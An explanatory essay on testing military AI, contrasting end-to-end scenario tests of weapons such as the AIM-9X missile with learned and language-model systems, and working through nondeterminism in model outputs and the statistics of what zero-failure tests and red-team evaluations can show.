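# Testing non-deterministic AI systems: what end-to-end scenario tests show about military AI, and what they cannot show

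## How weapons are tested, and why a few tests used to be enough

Test and evaluation is how an armed force finds out whether a weapon does its job before buying it in quantity. The best-known method is the end-to-end scenario test, in which testers put the whole system through a realistic situation, such as firing a missile at a manoeuvring drone, and score the result without examining the steps inside. Armed forces have accepted aircraft, radars and missiles on this kind of evidence for some seventy years. They now want to accept systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video. The same test supports much narrower conclusions about these systems, mostly because testers already knew so much about the older weapons before the first shot.

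The United States tests weapons in phases, which Congress's audit office, the GAO, defines in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In developmental testing, contractors and the government work together to give designers feedback while they can still change the design. In operational testing, the government alone checks whether the system is effective and suitable under realistic conditions, before full-rate production begins. Suitability covers matters such as reliability, meaning whether a unit in the field can keep the system working. The Air Force has run its tests through a single centre since 1951, a change it made partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a routine in which a system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that passes goes on to operational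 testing. There, people like its eventual users operate it in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. If it fails, it goes back to the engineers again.

### One missile, from scenario to decision

The AIM-9X is a short-range, heat-seeking missile that American fighters carry. With a helmet sight, a pilot can fire it at an aircraft well off to the side without turning toward the target.

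Testers of such a weapon start by listing the conditions that might change the result. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* works through an example for a precision-guided weapon. For fixed targets on land, it combines four kinds of terrain with two target orientations, two levels of contrast and two heights of the sun. Crews fly each of the 32 combinations three times. These are captive-carry runs, in which the weapon stays on the aircraft while its seeker searches for the target and recorders store what it finds. The score is the distance between the point the seeker selected and the point the planners had chosen. Testers score live shots by where the weapon lands, but they conduct few of them. The operational test against moving ships has 80 captive-carry runs and two live shots.

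An upgraded AIM-9X, the Block II, entered operational testing in April 2012. Only seven of its twelve live shots ended within lethal radius of the drone, according to DOT&E's *AIM-9X* report for fiscal 2014, and in July 2013 the Navy's programme executive withdrew the missile from testing. Investigators found that the inertial measurement unit, the sensor package that tracks the missile's own motion, was unreliable and that the flight software had a performance problem. The manufacturer, Raytheon, improved the production process and updated the software.

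The second attempt ran from June 2014 to March 2015. DOT&E's *AIM-9X* report for fiscal 2015 lists 19 scored launches, 26 captive-carry missions to check how the seeker acquired and tracked targets, 2,402 hours of captive carriage to measure reliability, and 20,000 simulation runs. Fifteen of the 19 launches achieved a lethal intercept. DOT&E judged the missile effective. It found the missile suitable on the F-15 and F-16 but not on the F/A-18, where aircraft software had caused 80 self-test failures. The Navy approved full-rate production in August 2015.

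Fifteen hits in nineteen would be thin evidence on their own. The striking number is the 20,000.

### What the few shots rested on

Simulated launches count as evidence only if the simulation is accurate, so much of the live firing was used to check it. *AIM-9X* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 2001) describes how this was done for the original missile. Raytheon built a simulation from the physics of flight and infrared sensing, and the simulation ran the missile's real flight software against an artificial target. Engineers compared predicted and measured speeds at about two million points, and nine in ten deviations were under three percent.

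Comparing the end of a flight is harder, because no two shots repeat perfectly. Small variations in the missile and its surroundings scatter the points at which it passes the target. The simulation therefore predicts a cloud of points: a probability density f over a plane through the target. For each live shot, testers find the height c of that density at the place where the real missile went by, and compute a tail probability:

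P = 1 − ∬ f(x, y) dx dy, taken over the region where f is greater than c.

A shot through the dense middle of the cloud gives a P near 1, and a shot at the fringe gives a P near 0. In the Institute's illustration, 93.1 percent of the probability lies where the cloud is denser than at the shot, so P is 0.069. If the simulation is correct, the values of P from many shots spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scenarios were. Each scenario therefore needs only one live shot, and a standard statistical procedure, Fisher's combined probability test, can pool shots from quite different scenarios to test the simulation. After 13 guided shots, 11 of them direct hits, the values looked roughly even, with perhaps slightly more at the low end. The programme planned 25 flights in all, compared with 166 live firings in the operational test of AMRAAM, an earlier radar-guided missile.

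The Institute added that such agreement does not show whether the weapon is any good, since a simulation can predict misses perfectly. Testers used the shots to validate the model, then used the model to assess the missile. DOT&E's *AIM-9X Air-to-Air Missile* report for 2004 describes the same approach at the end of the original programme. Testers validated the model's predictions with 22 operational missions, then used modelling to extend the assessment across the entire range of conditions in which pilots might use the missile.

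Conventional weapons also give different results from one trial to the next, so randomness alone does not set AI apart. Shells from a single gun scatter, but the scatter has causes that physics describes, and engineers can predict its shape before anyone fires.

Testers had to infer even more about the Trident II, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, because nobody can rehearse its real mission. Levy (2005), in *The Systems Analysis, Test, and Evaluation of Strategic Systems*, writes that traditional "shoot and score" testing could not meet the requirement at an affordable cost, and that a few successes show only that success is possible. The end-to-end tests therefore also collect data during flight, using instruments on the missile that relay satellite-navigation signals and record acceleration. Analysts use these data to estimate individual errors in the guidance system, such as gyroscope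 drift, and then calculate whether those errors account for the observed miss. Because the same basic sources of error affect every trajectory, analysts could use about a hundred Trident II flights of different kinds to refine one model, which predicts accuracy on untested trajectories with a stated confidence.

*Trustworthy Autonomy*, a 2020 Institute for Defense Analyses study by Porter, McAnally and colleagues, explains that test points can lie far apart because analysts infer what happens between them. This inference always relies on a model of what causes the outcome. Aerospace engineers are confident that the factors they vary in a flight test are the ones that drive an aircraft's performance, so they can test near the edges of the flight envelope and infer safety inside it. Their remaining doubts are about how precise the measurements are.

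Testers can rely on physics much less when they test software. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that statistical quality control works well for physical devices but not for programs. The aviation industry relies instead on people being able to read code. Engineers write down what the software must do and trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached may point to a missing test or requirement, or it may do something that nobody asked for.

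The strictest coverage measure in common use, applied to the most safety-critical software, requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the decision "A or B". A tester who tries A true with B false, and then both false, has seen both outcomes, but would not notice if the programmer had written just "A". Testing A false with B true exposes the mistake. A decision with 36 inputs has 2³⁶ possible combinations, nearly 69 billion, and testing them all at a hundred a second would take about 22 years. As few as 37 tests can satisfy the measure, which relies on knowledge of the decision's structure instead of testing the remaining combinations.

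A few tests were also enough for two reasons that testers seldom mention. First, the weapon's configuration was fixed. A result applies only to the test article, the exact version and configuration that testers tried, so a new version needs new evidence. DOT&E's *AIM-9X Block II Sidewinder* report for fiscal 2024 lists separate tests for a software update and for new hardware that would run the software already in service. Second, the missile has a narrow job that lasts seconds, and a human pilot decides whether the shape ahead is an enemy, whether to shoot, and what to do when the situation is unlike anything in the test plan. Commanders didn't need to test every such situation because they had a fair idea of how a trained person would respond.

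This testing was expensive and not always sufficient. A few tests were enough when a validated model supported them, but the 2024 report warned that there were too few live missiles to test the software update's two new capabilities, and that a shortage of realistic target aircraft was weakening the validation of the simulation. For another Navy missile, DOT&E's *AARGM-ER* report for 2025 did not give even a preliminary assessment, because the Navy had not yet demonstrated that all the new components worked together from the required range.

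### What a learned system takes away

A learned system's behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that engineers wrote. The usual form is the neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image enters as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces scores, perhaps 0.93 for "tank" and 0.04 for "truck". At first the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but the training program sets the weights. There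 may be several million of them, and reading them does not explain why the network gave a particular score.

With machine learning, testers first lose the physical model that let them predict performance between test points. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's office for developmental testing (DTE&A), says that testers can interpolate between test points only when they can describe the performance envelope, and that machine learning lacks an underlying theory from which to describe it. Porter and colleagues see a problem even in choosing which factors to test. Testers may carefully vary range, light and terrain while the network's output depends on something else that happens to accompany them. Unlike knowledge of aerodynamics, which carries over from one aircraft to another, experience with one machine learning system does not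 carry over to the next.

Specialists differ on how erratic such systems are. DTE&A describes chaotic changes in output after small changes in input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs get consistent responses, in line with the training data. Both descriptions can be true of one network, which may respond consistently to most inputs like those it was trained on but change its output abruptly around a few. Without a theory, nobody can identify those inputs beforehand.

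Learned systems also lack traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that the nearest thing they have to source code is the training process together with the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. Structural coverage can still be calculated, but it no longer exposes untested code. Every unit in a network takes some part in every calculation, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage.

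Whether an AI system's configuration stays fixed is partly a matter of choice. DTE&A calls the fixed configuration a thing of the past, arguing that developers design these systems to keep evolving. But most current models do not learn in the field, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023). Developers train and test them before deploying them, and a buyer can insist that the weights stay unchanged. There is still pressure to retrain, because the world drifts away from the training data, and each update can change performance considerably. A learned target detector also takes over part of the judgement that human operators used to deal with surprises. Porter and colleagues warn that anyone who expects human common sense from such a system does so at their own risk.

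This diagnosis does not apply equally to everything called AI. A route planner is AI by most definitions, and engineers can prove its algorithm correct without much difficulty, whereas a neural network for target detection has a different structure and different weaknesses. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Academies study that contains the two chapters above, makes this comparison and gives the fullest official account of how the old method came to fall short. Its committee examined whether the Air Force's test centre could rigorously test AI-enabled systems. It concluded that processes which had served most weapons well for 70 years, with their clean break between developmental and operational testing, did not suit AI and failed when applied to it. Except possibly in classified programmes, the Air Force had not yet bought any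 modern AI through its standard process for major programmes. The committee therefore reasoned from the design of the process and from what test leaders told it, without a long record of AI weapons that had passed their tests and then failed in service.

The study's introduction lists "probabilistic" among the traits that distinguish AI, but its later chapter on the future of testing corrects this. Most AI models are deterministic, because their weights and arithmetic are fixed. The noise comes from outside the model, from sensors, weather and lost data, and it affects every sensing system. The committee says two things are new: many of these models have no theory to explain how they behave when the data are noisy or corrupt, and their failures are often brittle and counter-intuitive. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, by contrast, counts neural networks among the systems that break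 aviation's assumption of determinism. The committee has the stronger argument, because a network with frozen weights can return the same answer to the same image a thousand times without becoming any easier to trace. Some learned systems, including chatbots, do add randomness when they produce an output, but that is a separate difficulty.

### Two questions

Testers can ask of any system whether it gives the right output and how it reaches that output. Engineers had largely answered the second question for a missile while designing it, so testers could use scenario tests to concentrate on the first. With a learned system, scenario tests still show whether the output was right in the scenarios tried, but the question of how the system reached it remains open.

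An example in the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues shows what testers can miss if they check only a program's outputs. A program must report when a traffic light is red. One version checks whether the red lamp is lit, while another reports red whenever neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. The tutorial presents the two as equivalent, and they are on any working traffic light. During a power cut, however, the second version reports red even though no lamp is lit. Both versions would pass every test on a working light, but a tester who read the second version's one line of code could find the problem without staging a power cut.

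Porter and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. Many roads have a rise in the ground at the edge, such as a kerb or a bank. Suppose a self-driving car has learned in training to steer by that rise. It stays on the road in every test its makers think of, but drives off a cliff on a mountain road where the ground falls away beyond the edge. No part of the car has broken. It has steered by the rise all along, while its testers thought it was steering by the edge of the road.

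The same authors compare a pressure-activated landmine with a sentry robot that fires at enemies who come too close. Both do much the same task without an operator. Nobody asks for the mine to be tested in novel situations, because everyone knows that pressure sets it off and can infer that it will not tell a valid target from an invalid one. With the robot, testers would first have to find out what it responds to. Until they do, they can learn little from each success beyond how the robot behaved on that occasion.

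They conclude from this that, contrary to how tests are usually scored, an unexpectedly good result should shake testers' confidence as much as an unexpectedly bad one, because either shows that they misunderstand the system. Commanders can plan around a weakness they know about. On this view, testing has to cover process as well as performance.

Porter and colleagues think the usual metrics work perfectly well for an autopilot that holds speed and altitude. Readable rules are not enough by themselves, because nobody can foresee how a large enough set of them will interact. But when a system makes complex decisions and nobody has a model of how it makes them, the researchers think the only other options are to test every situation, which is impossible in practice, or to field the system and accept a risk of unknown size.

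## Outputs that vary, and what a count of passed tests shows

Testers who cannot see how a system reaches its outputs can still run it many times and count the successes. They can then use a simple statistical formula to turn that count into a claim about reliability. The formula works equally well for opaque and transparent systems because it does not depend on knowing the mechanism. However, it assumes that each run provides independent evidence, and whether that is true depends partly on why the outputs vary.

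### Where the variation comes from

AI agents are programs that plan, call on other software and act on the results. Most use a large language model to do this, the same kind of model that chatbots use. Armed forces are buying these agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence systems continuously and present commanders with options.

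A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a separate step called decoding selects the next one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, call this the clearest source of randomness inside such a system. The decoding program first turns the scores z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

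T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can usually choose. Suppose a model is completing a report that begins "The vehicle at the bridge is a", and the only possible next tokens are "tank" with a score of 2, "truck" with 1 and "bus" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the middle row below.

| Temperature | "tank" | "truck" | "bus" |
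|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The scores are the same in every row. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading option, and a high one spreads it out.

The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 gives "tank", one from 0.665 to 0.910 gives "truck", and anything higher gives "bus". So the same model, with the same input, outputs "truck" about one time in four. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model uses that text to compute the next token, so one different word early on can lead to a quite different report.

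This randomness is easy to control in principle. The draws come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed, so a tester who fixes the seed and everything else will get the same draws again. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed cannot keep a live database from changing, prevent a connection from timing out, or ensure that a commercial provider runs the model under the same hidden conditions as the day before.

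Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment that asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

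The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it rounds the first sum back to 10²⁰. It would get 0.1 if it did the subtraction first. A language model adds up a huge number of products for every token, and when two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher.

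The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which can change from one run to the next. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch determines how the hardware splits up the sums. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the answer seems to them to vary at random, although no random number was drawn. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is mostly wrong, because the same multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times, gives exactly the same result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) also attributes the variation to a numerical cause rather than a stochastic one.

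When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable software was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers and the faster of two repeatable versions took 42.

A model's output can also vary with the hardware it runs on. Yuan and colleagues studied rounding error and numerical precision in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by running models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*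 (2026). The same paper notes that the Thinking Machines Lab remedy works on one type of chip at a time. A model tested in a data centre may therefore behave differently on the computer in a vehicle, so the description of the test article should include the chip.

Rounding affects some outputs more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes, and found that those near 0 or 1 hardly varied, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. In the example above, the probabilities of "tank" and "truck" both fall in that range. Repeat runs are most likely to give different answers when the vehicle is ambiguous, which is probably also when a commander most needs the answer.

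### How much outputs vary in practice

The largest measurement so far comes from software repair. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 500 real programming faults to fix and judged each repair with automated tests. They ran every agent ten times on the whole set, at two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's best pass through the set fixed between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points more of the faults than its worst. Setting the temperature to zero never narrowed this spread and sometimes widened it, and one agent's average success rate fell from 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature to 20.4 percent at zero.

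An average over 500 tasks hides most of what happens on each one. One of the agents fixed 34.4 percent of the faults on an average attempt. In five attempts, it fixed 52.9 percent at least once and only 15.5 percent every time. The higher figure is relevant to a developer who can retry and keep the best result, and the lower one to someone who gets a single attempt, as a gunner usually does.

Other recent studies also show that total scores vary less between runs than scores on individual tasks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, the standard deviation between rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points for total scores and 6.9 to 13.2 points for the same agent's score on the same task. On an expenses task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

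The variation also tends to be concentrated in particular scenarios. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, yet its overall quality index barely changed. An agent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which operates a computer through its screen, was more consistent. Out of 50 tasks, it earned full marks on 42 in all five runs and never earned them on six, so only two varied. Because variability differs between systems, testers have to measure it for each one, and a handful of runs measures it poorly. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 87 professional tasks and found that results on a quarter of them varied between pass, partial credit and fail. When they ran 50 of the 87 tasks another five times under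 the same settings, results varied on 46 percent.

A fixed image classifier has no sampling step, so on the same hardware it normally gives a recorded picture the same label every time, though it is still opaque and sensitive to small changes in the input. On real flights no two pictures are the same, so the results vary from sortie to sortie even with an unchanged classifier.

In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, written mainly for military readers, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) call machine learning models probabilistic even though their parameters stay fixed after training. They mean that any given answer has some chance of being wrong, which is not the same as varying between runs. In their example, a classifier inspects manufactured items in up to 30 image patches. If it is right on 95 percent of patches, the chance of at least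 one mistake on an item with 30 patches is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent, assuming that mistakes on different patches are independent. If the classifier instead got every patch wrong on some items and none wrong on the rest, only 5 percent of items would contain a mistake. Independence also matters a great deal when testers count passes.

### What a run of passes supports

Call the system's true reliability R, meaning the probability that it succeeds on one trial. If trials are independent, the probability that it passes n of them in a row is Rⁿ. A system with a reliability of 90 percent passes ten in a row about 35 percent of the time, so ten passes do little to rule it out. Testers therefore pick a number of trials so large that a system no better than R would probably have failed at least once. If they want to be confident at level C, they need

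Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

To show 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, a system must pass ln(0.10) / ln(0.90) = −2.303 / −0.1054 = 21.9 tests without a failure, which testers round up to 22. The same calculation applies to the other common targets.

| Reliability to show | Confidence | ln(1 − C) / ln(R) | Passes needed, with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 21.9 | 22 |
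| 95% | 95% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 298.1 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

To exclude a given failure rate at 95 percent confidence, testers need a number of consecutive passes roughly equal to three divided by that rate, so each tenfold cut in the rate requires ten times as many trials.

Twenty-two straight passes are evidence that a system's reliability is above 90 percent, because a system with a reliability of 90 percent or lower would pass all 22 trials less than one time in ten. This holds for a missile or a neural network, whether or not anyone understands how it works. It does not mean there is a 90 percent probability that the system is reliable, since that also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. The result also describes reliability over the whole mix of trials, so a system could pass with a reliability of 99 percent on most scenarios and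 20 percent on one that makes up a few percent of the mix.

Good systems can also fail the zero-failure test. A system with a true reliability of 97 percent will fail at least once in 22 trials almost half the time. To have a nine-in-ten chance of a clean run, a system needs a reliability of about 99.5 percent. Testers can allow for one failure if they decide to beforehand, but then they need 38 trials instead of 22. They can't keep starting again until a series comes out clean, because each new series gives the system another chance to pass by luck. A system with a reliability of exactly 90 percent has about one chance in ten of passing a single series of 22, but better than one in four of passing at least one series out of three.

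By the same arithmetic, the AIM-9X's 15 lethal intercepts in 19 launches would by themselves support only the claim that its reliability is at least about 62 percent, at 90 percent confidence.

### When trials are not what the formula assumes

The formula treats every trial as an independent draw. Test programmes seldom work like that. Realistic scenarios are expensive to design, so testers build a few and run each many times, and results within a scenario resemble one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If each scenario has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario, then n runs carry the information of

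n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose testers run 20 scenarios 15 times each and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, so 300 runs are worth about 38. More repeats would hardly help, because with 20 scenarios and this correlation the figure can never exceed 40. Spending the same 300 runs on 100 scenarios, three times each, would be worth 150.

This lowers the reliability that testers can claim. If all 300 runs pass and testers treat them as independent, they will report 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. If they count the runs as 38 trials, they can report only about 92 percent. Kaur warns that using the correction this way is a rule of thumb, because it describes how much an average varies, not how often all the runs pass. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate and puts reliability at about 95.5 percent in this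 case. By either calculation, the upper limit on the failure rate is at least four times the 1 percent implied by treating the runs as independent.

The correlation ρ can be higher than 0.5. In the 87 tasks that Sediqin and colleagues ran five times, differences between tasks accounted for a variance of 0.143 and differences between runs of the same task for 0.040, so ρ was 0.143 / 0.183, or 0.78. At that value, the 300 runs give about as much information as 25 independent runs. For the fixed image classifier on recorded pictures, every repeat gives the same result, so ρ is 1 and the 300 runs give exactly as much information as 20 independent runs.

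Repeated runs help testers find the scenarios where a system gives inconsistent results. The 16 inconsistent cases in *AgentLens* would look like passes or failures to anyone who ran them once. But whether a system is consistent in known scenarios is a separate question from whether it succeeds across a range of scenarios, and testers need to decide which one they want to answer.

Published results often omit information a reader needs to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which reports that four of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the document counts only the prompts that produced a bad response. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad. A reader therefore knows the share of prompts that produced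 a bad response (1.2 percent, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent), but can't recover the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate users would encounter.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. Repairing it after a failure breaks this assumption, so testers who want a run without failures must start counting again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Agents can also change without any repair. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent which keeps a memory of its work is not the same test article from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change. Testers can keep the system stable by wiping its memory before every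 trial, but they are then testing the agent only as it will be on its first day in the field.

A count of passed tests supports a claim about operational reliability only if conditions occur about as often in the tests as they would in operations. Military testers usually don't choose conditions this way, for good reasons. In DOT&E's guided-weapon example, crews fly every combination of conditions equally often because that is the best way to learn which conditions matter. This produces a success rate for an equal mix of conditions, which analysts must reweight to estimate the success rate in a particular campaign. Reweighting can't account for conditions that were never tested.

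Finally, a person or program has to decide whether each trial succeeded. With a missile, testers can measure the miss distance. When an agent has written an intelligence summary or a plan, another program usually does the grading, and it may be wrong. Sediqin and colleagues reran the benchmark's own grading code on saved outputs from five agents, covering 97 tasks that already had official scores. Each agent had between 15 and 24 recorded passes across the full set, and between two and nine of those were graded as failures the second time. There were one or two errors in the other direction.

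If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the system appears to fail half as often as it does. Fifty-nine passes without a failure then support, at 95 percent confidence, a reliability of at least 90 percent rather than 95. More trials cannot reveal the judge's errors, because the same judge scores them all.

### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Engineers debated what testing could show about ordinary software long before language models. Civil aviation standards commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and two papers published in 1993 examined whether testing could ever demonstrate a rate that low.

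*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, explains why even a fully deterministic program has a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and for any given input it is either right or wrong, but inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures do too. In the paper's model, if each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

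Suppose a system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

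Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not easily solve this problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, the running time was 74,364 and the estimate was 1,054. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold but the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold, because testers find the frequent faults early and the remaining ones appear rarely.

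Engineers have also tried to build very reliable systems by having several moderately reliable programs vote on the output. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify the independence. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had separate teams write 27 versions of a program from one specification and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini offer one reason, that some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every version fail. Repeated runs of a test scenario aren't independent either, because they share the scenario's difficulty, so 300 results can carry only as much information as 38 independent ones.

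Littlewood and Strigini's own argument concerns what a clean record allows anyone to predict. They take an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another ten without failure is 99 percent, and the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is 50 percent. In general, the record supports a 50 percent chance that the system will last as long again, so an observer who wants that chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion.

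The calculation changes if the observer has good reason to trust the system before testing, but that reason has to be very strong. Someone who needs an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, and can test it for only a thousand, must already more or less believe it will run that long when the test begins. Engineers can justify such a belief about a mechanical product, for example by building a part to survive far more stress than it will ever meet. Since strength varies smoothly with load, a part that survives high stress will also survive low stress. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from excessive stress.

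These results set no fixed limit on how much testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written about twenty years after they first submitted the original paper, Littlewood and Strigini complain that others credit them with such a limit, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000. How much a tester can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for, and faster computers have made simulated testing much cheaper. Butler and Finelli also allow for an exception. A system that handles one input a day, but that testers can exercise at ten inputs a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Some military decisions are about that rare. As trials get cheaper, however, Littlewood and Strigini expect the doubt to shift to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that judges success can be trusted.

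Standards differ on how to treat statistical evidence of software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an avionics standard that gives no guidance on models for predicting software reliability, because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Some engineers concluded from the 1993 arguments that software should be certified on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reject that conclusion, arguing that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, those who decide whether to use the system should know it.

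Most weapons never had to meet the billion-hour standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that makes a system less safe in itself may protect its users from the enemy. Any test range can run 22 well-chosen independent trials of a target detector that should be right nine times in ten. It is still hard to test for failures that are rare but intolerable, such as an attack on friendly troops.

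Kaur's paper, from July 2026, works out where one case turns into the other. Its subject is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from an AI model, and it asks how far a result with no harmful outputs should move anyone's beliefs. The comparison is between two hypotheses: that the model produces harm at some rate p, and that it does so at a lower rate rp. With r at 0.5, the safer model is harmful half as often. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis by

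Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The smaller Λ₀ is, the stronger the evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the rate being tested is one in a hundred, Λ₀ is about 0.07, and a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds of the safer hypothesis against the other by nearly 14. If the rate is one in a thousand, Λ₀ is 0.77 and a clean result is barely evidence, because a model that produces harm at that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59 percent of the time.

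Two theorems follow. Let N be the largest number of independent trials anyone can afford, and τ the factor by which a clean result must shrink the odds. The boundary lies at a harm rate of about

p_min = −ln(τ) / (N(1 − r)).

Above this rate, a feasible number of clean trials always provides the required evidence, and testers can calculate that number before they begin. Below it, no feasible number is enough, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 trials, r at 0.5, and a requirement only that the odds halve, the boundary is 1.4 in 100,000. The boundary also depends on the stakes. If fielding an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds must shrink a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean trials at a rate of one in a hundred and 92,097 at one in ten thousand.

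Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and rests on a result from 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, since few developers publish measured ones. The paper adds to the older, pessimistic work by covering failures common enough to lie above the boundary. For these, a moderate number of tests with no failures is good evidence and can even outweigh a single observed failure, so critics who dismiss all such tests are wrong about common failures.

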